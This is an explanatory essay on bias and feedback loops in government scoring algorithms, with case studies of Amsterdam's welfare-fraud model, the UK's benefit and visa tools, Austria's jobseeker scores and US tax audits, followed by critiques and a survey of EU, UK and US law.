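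Few welfare agencies had been as careful as Amsterdam's. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by journalists who had investigated similar systems elsewhere, reports that Rotterdam had never tested whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and that France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam's officials, with the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal in mind, consulted outside experts, tested for bias before launch and gave the journalists the code.

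Smart Check scored each applicant using 15 facts, including assets, earlier benefit claims and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose a type of model that shows how much each fact adds to the score. Anyone who scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

The model's weak point was the label "investigation-worthy". The engineers trained it on 3,400 past investigations in which officials had decided whether the label applied, a judgement the city admitted was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases carried the label, whereas caseworkers had been flagging only about 7% of the city's welfare population.

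Amsterdam then had to choose a measure of fairness, and it chose the number of people wrongly flagged as a share of everyone in their group, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports calculated this measure and three others for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
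| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants in the first three rows. In the last row it was harsher on Dutch applicants, because a flag against them was more often a mistake. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data counted as worth investigating. With such different base rates, an imperfect model could not have treated both groups equally on every measure.

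To test the model on newer cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the people it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. On the city's chosen measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

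The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they automate a job. The caseworkers showed the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

Rambachan and Roth's bias reversal could explain why a model trained on past investigations differed so much from the caseworkers who had started them. If caseworkers referred Dutch applicants for investigation on weaker grounds, fewer of those investigations would have found a problem, and the model would have learned that Dutch applicants were a lower risk. The gap between 47% and 60% fits this explanation. It could also have arisen because investigators judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, or because non-Dutch applicants made more mistakes when filling in forms in a second language. The first two explanations are data bias, and the third is closer to systems bias. The published figures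 are not enough to tell them apart.

The engineers then reweighted the training data. Among applicants who had warranted investigation, they gave more weight to those with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western nationalities. They did the reverse for applicants who had needed no investigation. On the 2021–22 applications, this almost closed the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups.

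Other gaps stayed or grew. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, because the engineers had corrected only for nationality. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and that gap widened. The gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong also widened. Lighthouse Reports compares this to a game of whack-a-mole in which reducing one bias will "always" increase another. "Always" is a little too strong, since a more accurate model can shrink several gaps together, but reweighting does not add information that would make a model more accurate.

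From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model to screen all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The pilot also failed to meet the city's other aims. Investigations mostly increased, and their chance of finding a problem barely changed. In late November 2023, Amsterdam announced it would shelve the project. *Researchworthiness*, the City of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms, now lists it as out of use.

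The system probably flagged too many people because cases that deserved investigation were much more common in its training data than among ordinary applicants. Suppose half of the training cases deserved investigation, compared with 7% of ordinary applicants. A score of 0.56 means odds of 56 to 44 in the training data. Among ordinary applicants, the odds would be about 13 times lower, so the same score would mean a chance of about 9%. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold.

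Nobody has explained the reversed bias as convincingly. The engineers had checked their correction on applications more than a year old, and the mix of applicants may have changed since then. The correction may also have fitted quirks in the older data, or chance may have affected the results, since the pilot lasted only three months. A feedback loop did not cause the reversal, because the city never retrained the model on the pilot's results.

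A few problems limit the audit. Privacy law kept the journalists from seeing individual records, so the city ran their tests and returned totals. The city could not exactly reproduce its earlier split between training and test data, and its figures for the reweighted model differ somewhat from those in its bias report. Lighthouse Reports found no sign that anyone had adjusted the numbers, which largely agree with internal documents.

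Some opponents would have rejected Smart Check even if the pilot had succeeded and equalised the wrongful flags. The city's Participation Council, whose 15 members include benefit recipients and their advocates, wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that screening everyone by algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

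### Universal Credit advances

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) kept using a machine-learning model after finding large differences between groups. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. The model marks some of these requests as high-risk, and an official then approves or declines them. In 2024–25 the department paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion.

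DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares groups using two ratios. One shows how often the model referred a group's requests to an official, relative to a comparison group. The other shows how often those referrals were "correct", meaning that the official refused the advance. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and DWP calls anything below 0.8 or above 1.25 "notable".

| Group | Compared with | Referrals | Correct referrals |
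|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The ratio for people aged 66 and over was 49, but they made up only 0.1% of the data and usually qualified through a younger partner.

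The department looks for "consistency". If the model refers a group more often and those referrals are correct more often, the department takes this as a sign that the model is tracking fraud. It was satisfied with the results for couples and for people who reported an illness because both ratios were below 1. It accepted that the results for non-UK nationals and for everyone over 44 needed attention.

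Under this test, the department can count an outcome as "good" even when the model wrongly refers one group more often than another. Suppose the model refers 200 of every 10,000 requests from single claimants, and officials refuse 60 of them. The other 140 people were wrongly referred. At the published ratios, the model would refer 166 of every 10,000 requests from couples, 12 correctly and 154 wrongly. Couples would be referred less often than single people but wrongly referred more often.

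The result for non-UK nationals looks worse on the measure that Amsterdam chose. If UK nationals had the same 140 wrongful referrals per 10,000 requests, non-UK nationals would have about 322. Whatever the real referral rates are, non-UK nationals face at least 2.27 times as many wrongful referrals per request as UK nationals. But each one does less harm than in Amsterdam. When officials approve a request that the model has flagged, the median delay is one day.

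Nationality is not one of the model's risk factors, according to *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) by the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in the UK. Some other detail in the claims must therefore act as a proxy for nationality, but the published figures do not show which one. The IMA saw classified information about the model and closed its inquiry in August 2026, satisfied that safeguards were in place.

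The bias is also hard to classify. Fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a high referral rate for "non-UK nationals" may partly reflect people pretending to belong to that group. The label is an official's decision to refuse payment, which may be wrong. The model shows systems bias if the refusals are correct and fraudulent requests are more common in one group, but data bias if officials refuse honest people from that group more readily.

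Age was the only protected characteristic that the department could test. Fewer than 70% of the people the model flagged had given usable answers to the optional equality questions, so the department published nothing on race, sex or disability. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that an earlier internal analysis, from February 2024, had found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, uses reported illness and nationality as proxies for disability and ethnicity. The department now rejects that use of the figures, with some justification, because many illnesses are not disabilities in law. But without those proxies, the public has no measurement for most of the groups that equality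 law protects.

The system could create a feedback loop. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's entry in the government's register of algorithms, the model learns from the outcomes of past advances, and the department retrains it when performance falls or a fairness check finds disparities. The department also sends officials a random sample of low-risk requests and does not tell them which requests the model considered risky. The random sample is a safeguard against selective labels and a simple form of deliberate exploration. It helps most if the department also retrains the model on the results.

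The department responded to the disparities by promising to retrain the model and repeat the analysis. It saw "minimal concerns" of discrimination in the meantime, partly because a person makes every final decision. It also says the model is about three times as good at finding fraud as a control sample. But the savings are modest. In Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, the department's most senior official put the direct saving at less than £5 million over three years from around 7,000 rejected requests, or at most about £700 per request.

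### A second model, for claim reviews

The department is now trying AI on people who already receive Universal Credit. Its Targeted Case Reviews check whether claimants have been paid too much or too little, as Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that the department was testing a model to help select claims for these reviews, and that staff would make all the decisions. Researchers warned that some claimants might be disadvantaged.

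Four weeks earlier, the department had answered a question from the Conservative MP Ben Spencer (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). He asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The department replied that it did not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates.

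The reply is compatible with the test, because a review of a claim's accuracy is not formally a fraud investigation. The difference may mean little to a claimant who has to find documents to keep her benefit. A review can also uncover underpayments, so being selected is not always bad for her, and a fair test of the new model would need to count the underpayments found. There is no public evidence yet about which kind of bias the model has, if any.

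### The Home Office visa tool

The clearest allegation of a feedback loop concerns the "streaming tool", an algorithm that the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used to rate visa applicants red, yellow or green. No court ever examined the tool. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a campaign group, and Foxglove, a legal non-profit, alleged that people with "suspect" nationalities received worse ratings and that the ratings played a major role in the outcome of applications. Computer Weekly reported that the Home Office admitted having a list of riskier countries but would not name them.

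JCWI asked for a judicial review, arguing that the tool discriminated directly on grounds of race and was irrational because it fed on its own results. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020) describes this loop. Officials were more likely to refuse applicants from a listed country, and the high number of refusals then became a reason to keep the country on the list. JCWI also argued that the ratings encouraged confirmation bias, since an official who sees a red rating may look harder for reasons to refuse.

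Suppose officials would refuse 10% of applicants from each of two countries under the same scrutiny, but refuse 20% of those rated red. If the Home Office lists every country with a refusal rate above 15% and rates their applicants red, a country that starts on the list will stay there and the other will never join it. The first country's record will seem to justify its place every year, even if its original listing was a mistake.

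In this example the inequality persists without growing. Chai Patel of JCWI went further and called the bias "self-amplifying", according to EIN, an immigration-law news site. For that to be true, extra refusals would have to worsen a country's rating, and the worse rating would have to cause still more refusals. This could happen as a country moved from green to yellow to red. Measuring it would have required the list and the refusal rates before and after each change, but the list was secret.

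The Home Office suspended the tool before the case was heard. Government lawyers wrote on 3 August 2020 that the department would stop using it "pending a redesign", according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), and the suspension took effect on 7 August. JCWI said this "effectively concedes the claim". But no court ruled on whether the tool was discriminatory or irrational, and an organisation can withdraw a system to avoid a lawsuit without accepting the allegations against it.

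The interim replacement ignored nationality and sorted people by personal attributes such as evidence of previous travel, according to Civil Service World's *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*. That would have removed the most obvious source of bias, but it might not have ended the loop. An applicant refused with the old tool's help would have less travel to show, so her earlier refusal could count against her even if nobody recorded her nationality.

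### Austria's jobseeker scores

The Austrian employment service, the AMS, had the opposite problem from Amsterdam. Its scores seemed fairly accurate, but it planned to concentrate support on jobseekers with middling prospects (group B) rather than those with good (A) or poor (C) prospects.

Its designers, Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), published one of the formulas in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*. The formula adds up points for each jobseeker and converts the total, *x*, into a probability of finding short-term work:

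probability = 1/(1 + *e*^−*x*)

Being a woman subtracted 0.14 from the total, and being over 50 subtracted 0.70. Childcare responsibilities subtracted another 0.15, but only for women. Subtracting 0.14 multiplies the odds of finding work by 0.87, so if a man had a 67% chance, an otherwise identical woman would have about 64%.

One argument for including sex in the model is that a model without it would overestimate women's chances, and the AMS needs to know about obstacles if it aims to help the people who face them. The deduction could also help women get support. The threshold for group A was 66%, so the man with a 67% chance would go into A, while the woman with 64% would go into B and be offered more support.

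The objection concerns the other end of the scale, where people with less than a 25% chance of longer-term work would go into group C. Suppose a woman has a 24% chance with the service's full support and a 20% chance without it. Placing her in group C removes that support and lowers her chance to 20%. If this happens to enough women like her, the next model will give such women a 20% chance. That score will be accurate, partly because the AMS withdrew its support. A lender's high interest charges can confirm its own forecasts through the same performative effect.

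Nobody has measured that effect in Austria. It depends on whether full support works better than what group C would have received instead, and on whether advisers would have overruled the scores, as the AMS said they could. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) argues that the scores would shape advisers' decisions in practice, partly because the service was under pressure to save time and money. The existing evidence therefore shows systems bias and a plausible route to reinforcing bias.

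The AMS did not try to debias the scores, and it is unclear whether doing so would have helped. Raising women's scores could have kept some of them out of group C but moved others from B into A, where they would have got less help. Changing what each group received would have addressed the problem more directly.

The dispute went to the courts instead. Austria's data protection authority prohibited the system in August 2020, before a national launch planned for January 2021. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December. Three years later the Supreme Administrative Court set aside that judgment and sent the case back. Much of the argument was about data protection law and how heavily advisers would rely on the scores, so these rulings did not settle whether scoring people by sex was fair.

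### Tax audits in the United States

The American case shows how much can depend on which outcome a public body pursues. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race or use it to select audits. Yet Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

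The researchers, who included economists from the US Treasury, analysed about 148 million tax returns. They used names and neighbourhoods to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black. Their estimates of the gap span a wide range because this method is uncertain, but even the lowest is large.

Most of the racial gap in IRS audits arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for workers on low incomes. The IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants, so auditing poor people more than rich ones does not fully explain the gap.

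To find the cause, the researchers trained their own selection models on IRS audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, which avoids the problem of selective labels.

Whether Black claimants were audited more often depended on what the model was designed to do. A model designed to find the most unpaid tax did not select them at a higher rate than other claimants. Models designed to avoid audits that found nothing, or to find only wrongly claimed credits and not other unpaid tax, tended to select them more often. Limiting audits of more complicated returns, such as those with business income, had a similar effect.

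Suppose one kind of return has a 60% chance of containing an error worth $1,000, and another has a 30% chance of containing one worth $10,000. An agency that wants as few fruitless audits as possible will choose the first kind, although auditing the second would recover an average of $3,000 per return instead of $600. If Black taxpayers file more returns of the first kind, that agency will audit them more often even if every prediction is accurate.

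This resembles the American health-care program that predicted cost instead of illness. If audits are meant to recover unpaid tax, the chance of finding any error is a poor proxy for that goal, and a better label corrects the problem. But the IRS had practical reasons for its approach. It can check many credit claims cheaply by post, while business returns take longer and need more experienced auditors. It also reasonably wants to avoid bothering people who have done nothing wrong. A different target would serve some of these aims better and others worse.

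The new targets worked in simulations, but the researchers did not change any real audits. In May 2023, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel told the Senate that the agency's initial work supported the finding of a racial gap. In September he announced a substantial cut in postal audits of the tax credit. This should reduce the number of Black taxpayers affected, but it is a different remedy from the one the researchers tested.

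### Where there was a loop

None of the five cases provides measurements that demonstrate a feedback loop. The visa tool comes closest, because JCWI identified how refusals fed back into the system, but the evidence needed to confirm it never became public. The British benefits model and the Austrian scores could both have formed loops, since each learned from outcomes that its own use could affect. The American study measured an existing inequality and traced it to the choice of prediction target. Amsterdam's model carried over a bias from past investigations, and the city stopped the pilot before its results could become training data.

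| System | Inequality reported | Kind of bias | What officials or researchers tried | What followed | Loop or inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, Smart Check | More wrongful flags for non-Dutch applicants and men, then for Dutch applicants and women | Probably data bias | Reweighting by nationality | City shelved it in 2023 | Inherited from past investigations |
| DWP, benefit advances | More referrals of older claimants and non-UK nationals | Unclear | Promise to retrain | Still in use after the 2025 assessment | Inherited or unexplained; loop possible but not measured |
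| Home Office, visa tool | Worse ratings for some nationalities | Alleged reinforcing bias | Sorting without nationality | Withdrawn in 2020 with no ruling | Loop alleged but not measured |
| Austria, jobseeker scores | Lower scores for women | Systems bias | No debiasing | Ban, then years of litigation | Inherited; loop plausible but not measured |
| IRS, audit selection | Black taxpayers audited 2.9 to 4.7 times as often | Choice of target, as in the health-care program | A different target, in simulation | Cut in postal audits of the tax credit | Inherited; no loop measured |

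## What can be changed besides the model?

Without changing its model, an organisation can explain its decisions and let people appeal them, stop making the prediction, or spend money on reducing the inequality that the model would otherwise pass on. Some of these remedies address systems bias, which better data cannot remove. But there is little evidence on how well they work, and the law mostly requires organisations to look for bias rather than end it.

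### A bandage for a bandage

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that fairness is a property of the whole organisation that makes a decision, including its staff, its rules and its dealings with the public. On this view, statistics about the algorithm alone reveal little about what happens to people. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, had earlier co-written a textbook on fairness in machine learning, an experience he calls an "exercise in disillusionment".

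He asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS's error rates. Courts would still be jailing people for what they might do, and defendants would still struggle to challenge their scores. Equal error rates would not settle whether these practices were just.

Narayanan's main example is hiring software that scores applicants on recorded video interviews, or on how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of no vendor that has let outsiders check whether the scores predict job performance. A useless program that scored people at random could pass a bias audit, because it would select men and women at the same rate. When journalists tested one product, they got a much higher score for the same video after digitally adding a bookshelf behind the candidate.

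Narayanan suspects that employers buy such tools because they don't know how to choose good staff and would rather not admit it. The software covers up a broken hiring process, and the fairness correction patches the software, so the correction is "a bandage for a bandage". The tools mostly screen applicants for low-paid work in shops and call centres. An audit of one tool would miss the inequality between these applicants and people who never face such screening, because it compares only the people who have to use the tool.

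He names broken institutions as the first of three causes of harm that persists despite a decade of research on fairness. The second is the lack of explanations and appeals. Organisations resist offering them because they require staff, and saving on staff was often the reason to automate.

The third cause is political disagreement. In 2016 Amazon chose which American neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery, and said it based the choice on cost and efficiency. White residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a neighbourhood that qualified. If Amazon's figures were accurate, this was systems bias, and someone has to decide how much of a country's inequality a retailer should offset. Narayanan thinks that decision belongs to democratic politics rather than to researchers choosing a formula. He may be right, but Amazon has to choose where to deliver before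 the public reaches agreement.

He concedes that organisations acted in a few cases where a discriminatory algorithm really was the problem. Facebook changed how it delivered adverts, Amazon scrapped its CV-screening tool, and a British police force changed a risk tool that seemed to flag too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. He credits public scrutiny and legal pressure for these changes. The facial-analysis programs and the American health-care program could be added to this list, so the record of technical fixes is probably somewhat better than he suggests. He also accepts that it is hard to test whether small fixes delay deeper reform, as many critics assume.

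### Five traps for designers

Narayanan's title echoes an earlier paper by people who build fairness tools, *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019). The paper describes five "traps" that designers fall into when they treat a model as separate from the people around it. Two of its five writers had also worked on the urn model of predictive policing.

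The framing trap is modeling only part of a system when the whole system has to be fair. A fairness guarantee that holds for a tool's recommendations can then fail for the court's decisions, because judges may follow the recommendations less often for one group, as they did in Kentucky.

The ripple effect trap is the closest to reinforcing bias. Designers fall into it when they overlook how a new tool changes its users' behaviour and values. Judges sentence people for several reasons, including rehabilitation and deterrence, but a risk score quantifies only dangerousness. Selbst and colleagues warn that this may lead courts to give dangerousness more weight.

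The portability trap is reusing a fairness method where it does not fit. An employer screening CVs may worry little about letting through a weak candidate, since interviewers will catch the mistake, but a court must worry much more about wrongly jailing someone. The formalism trap is treating fairness as a formula when it also depends on procedure. It is illegal to fire a worker because of her race but legal to fire her for stealing, although the outcome is the same.

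Designers who start from a piece of software may never ask whether anyone should build it. Selbst and colleagues call this the solutionism trap.

The paper recommends defining the system to include at least one human element as well as the software, for example by testing how judges respond to a score. In Kentucky, such a test could have revealed the judges' uneven use of the recommendations. The paper explains how a fairness guarantee can fail but does not measure how often this happens.

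### The case against predicting individuals

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) raises a more sweeping objection to "predictive optimization", which it defines as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then deciding about that person based on the prediction. The definition covers scoring defendants with COMPAS, but not PredPol, which makes predictions about places, or a program that imitates human graders, which predicts nothing about the future.

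*Against Predictive Optimization*, which Narayanan co-wrote, reviews 387 reports, articles and web pages, selects eight important systems and checks each for seven flaws. Four are familiar from earlier cases: a label that differs from the real goal, data from the wrong population, conflicting error rates and people gaming the score. The other three are that social outcomes are hard to predict, that proper appeals use up the savings from automation, and that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision.

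That last flaw matters most for feedback loops. A court's decision can affect the outcome it predicts, unlike the decision to carry an umbrella, which can rest on a forecast alone because it doesn't affect the rain. Setting a higher bail because of a high risk score can make a defendant more likely to reoffend, and reminding defendants of their court dates reduces the number who fail to appear. A court that only ranks people by their risk of missing a hearing may never discover that a reminder would have worked.

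Wang and colleagues found at least some evidence of every flaw in every system, but much of it was partial or circumstantial. They chose the eight systems for their importance, so the results cannot show that all such systems fail. In their 2023 draft, they called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that a developer should have to show how a system avoids the flaws before anyone uses it. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they wrote instead that these concerns cause the practice "to fail on its own terms". They accept that the burden of proof should be lighter when little is at stake, as when a travel agency predicts who might want a holiday.

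One alternative they offer is for a college to set a minimum standard and hold a lottery among everyone who meets it. The college would also see how a wider range of students perform, which would reduce the problem of selective labels. Another is for governments to write rules for broad categories of people. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American authorities prioritized groups such as health-care workers and older people instead of ranking individuals by their predicted risk of death. They did so partly because of risk and partly because health workers had put themselves in danger for others. People could understand those rules and argue about them.

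Rules have their own problems, since organised groups can lobby for a place near the front of the queue. But officials can weigh several aims at once when they write rules, whereas machine learning requires them to state the goal in advance. Narayanan draws here on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators discover what they value by comparing actual policies.

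### Wisconsin's dropout scores

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department predicted how likely pupils in the later years before high school were to graduate on time. The predictions used more than 40 facts, including race, family income and test results. The system ran long enough for researchers to study whether predicting individual outcomes was worthwhile. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) followed about 215,000 pupils.

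The system sorted pupils well. About 97% of those it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and just under 70% of the high-risk group. A high-risk label was supposed to bring extra help, and if that help had got the pupil to graduate on time, the prediction would have been wrong.

To find out whether the high-risk label helped, the researchers compared pupils just on either side of the cut-off, who were otherwise nearly alike. Labelled pupils were about 5 percentage points more likely to graduate, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12 points, so the true effect could have been zero. One possible reason the study found no firm evidence of a benefit is that schools often had no clear plan for using the scores. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the department did not prescribe what schools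 should do and that nobody systematically recorded what they did.

Perdomo and colleagues then compared two models for choosing whom to help. The individual model used everything known about each pupil. The school model used only facts about the school and district, such as funding and average test scores, and gave every pupil in the same setting the same score. Each model selected the 11% of pupils with the lowest predicted chance of graduating. The graduation rate was 61% in the individual model's group and 68% in the school model's group.

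In a test set of 40,000 pupils, each model would pick 4,400. If help raised every pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, helping either model's picks would produce 220 extra graduates, even though the individual model would be better at finding future dropouts.

The conclusion depends on help working equally well for both groups. If help instead prevented one in eight dropouts, the individual model would keep roughly 215 pupils in school and the school model 176, because their groups contain about 1,716 and 1,408 pupils who would otherwise drop out. The estimate of 5 points comes from pupils near the cut-off, so it is weak evidence about the effect on those in the greatest difficulty. Perdomo and colleagues found no sign that the effect differed between groups of pupils. They also suggest that the school model's group, with better attendance and test scores, may respond better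 to help.

Cost could also change which method reaches more future dropouts. If an education department has $100,000 and help costs $100 a pupil, it can help 1,000 pupils. Spending $20,000 of that on individual predictions leaves enough for 800. At the graduation rates above, the department would reach about 320 future dropouts with the school method and about 312 with the individual method.

Choosing schools also allows help that can't be targeted using individual scores, such as smaller classes and better buildings. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. More than two-thirds of the pupils in those five were Black or Hispanic, and over 90% qualified for free or cheaper lunches. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that school-level prediction was equally reliable and "much more actionable", though "equally" is a slight overstatement given the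 gap between 61% and 68%.

The school method would mainly disadvantage struggling pupils at successful schools. About 10% of the test pupils fell outside the school model's high-risk group even though the individual model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying the results to places that are less segregated than Wisconsin or otherwise unlike it. The state did not try the school method, so the comparison rests on records and assumptions.

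Wisconsin's scores had a racial bias too. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, white pupils scored around 35% and non-white pupils around 60%. A school that started with the lowest scores would have helped the white pupils first. Perdomo and colleagues think that existing technical methods could correct this. The correction would make the order in which pupils were helped fairer, but the help itself may not have worked. This is close to what Narayanan means by a bandage for a bandage.

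### If people make the decision instead

The strongest reply to these critics is that without the algorithm, a judge, manager or caseworker still has to make the decision, and that person may be just as biased and harder to check. In the New York bail simulation, the model did better than the judges. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, caseworkers who had shown a bias of their own kept making the decisions.

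Wang and colleagues agree that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and biased, but not that it is the only alternative. In one study they cite, a formula using two facts about a defendant predicted reoffending nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137. A court could print such a formula on a card for anyone to challenge. This would make appeals easier, though the formula would still carry forward any difference in base rates.

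Letting judges override an algorithm has mixed results. Narayanan cites a study in which 10% of judges made better predictions than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they had information that the software lacked. The other 90% did no better. But judges sometimes override a score for reasons unrelated to prediction, such as the belief that a very young defendant deserves less blame.

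Comparing a model with a judge also assumes that somebody has to be detained. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. People considered jail so harmful that, by Stevenson and Mayson's estimate, no existing risk tool could identify anyone dangerous enough to justify detention. Other surveys might produce a different threshold for detention. If this one is right, replacing the judge with a better predictor would improve a practice that the court should mostly give up.

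### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The lack of an effective appeal badly harmed families in the Netherlands. During the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused parents of childcare-benefit fraud, about 30,000 of them according to Wang and colleagues. The authority used an automated risk score to help choose which claims to check. Officials then demanded that families repay whole benefits, often tens of thousands of euros, sometimes over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. The prime minister and his cabinet resigned in January 2021.

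A proper explanation could have stopped many of these cases early. A parent who learns that her March form lacks a signature can send a signed one within days, but she can't correct the mistake if she is told only that she owes €20,000. Explanations might also have exposed the bias before 2020, when the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had unlawfully used nationality in its risk scoring.

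Appeals alone would not have been enough, because they can correct factual mistakes, but when officials have correctly applied a cruel rule, the rule itself has to be changed. Parents could go to court, and some did, although Narayanan uses the scandal as an example of accusations without an opportunity for appeal. For years, until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court accepted that a small error could cost a family its entire benefit.

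Appeals can also keep false accusations out of later training data, but they do this unevenly if some people are less able to appeal. Suppose officials wrongly record fraud by 100 people in each of two groups, and every appeal succeeds. If 60 people in the first group appeal and only 20 in the second, the corrected records will still contain 40 false cases in the first group and 80 in the second. A model trained on those records would predict twice as much fraud in the second group. An agency can avoid this by rechecking a random sample of cases itself, including those nobody appealed.

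### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate provisions for bad data and for feedback loops. Both apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit and policing.

Article 10 requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The invented company's promotion files could meet that standard, because they accurately recorded an unequal workplace. But Article 10 also requires developers to look for biases likely to cause unlawful discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", and to take appropriate measures against them. It therefore covers some systems bias as well as data bias.

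Article 15(4) applies to systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must address any loops that remain. A lender whose model updates itself every night is clearly covered. One that builds a new model each year might argue that its system does not "continue to learn", although Article 10 would still apply to the new training data. A model that never changes can also be part of a loop, because the plumber's lower income will still count against her.

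Neither article yet binds lenders or employers. The duties for uses such as credit and hiring were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. For AI built into certain regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028.

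The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also lets more organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The original Act gave that permission only to developers of high-risk systems. The amendment extends it, subject to safeguards, to organisations that use those systems and to other AI systems. Developers can also rely on it while they prepare for the later duties. This removes one obstacle to auditing for bias, but it does not oblige anyone to collect the data.

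Developers of high-risk systems will still have to monitor them after release. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the European Commission no longer has to set a binding template for the monitoring plans and must instead issue guidance by 2 September 2027. Whether monitoring detects reinforcing bias will depend largely on whether the plans include tracking people over time, because a yearly check of error rates could easily miss a loop in which refusal lowers applicants' incomes and makes later refusals more likely.

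### Britain and the United States

Britain's main equality duty, in the Equality Act 2010, already requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. The second aim covers inequalities even when the data records them accurately, so the duty can apply to systems bias. The duty is also continuing, so a public body that ignored evidence of a growing disparity would risk breaching it.

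Ed Bridges, a campaigner, sued South Wales Police after it scanned his face in public with facial recognition software, and the force lost the case in 2020. The software's manufacturer would not disclose details of its training data, which it considered commercially confidential. The Court of Appeal held that the force should still have satisfied itself, directly or through independent testing, that the software had no unacceptable racial or sex bias.

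The duty governs how a public body reaches a decision but does not guarantee a fair result. An authority that examines good evidence and considers the alternatives may have complied even if it keeps an unequal system. The duty also does not cover private lenders and employers, except when they carry out public functions, although the Act's ban on discrimination applies to them.

In the United States, the federal government has moved away from disparate-impact law, the part of the law that best fits systems bias. This law covers neutral-looking rules, like the one in the promotion model, even when nobody intended harm. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints against employers, moved to close cases that relied only on disparate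 impact. In December, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

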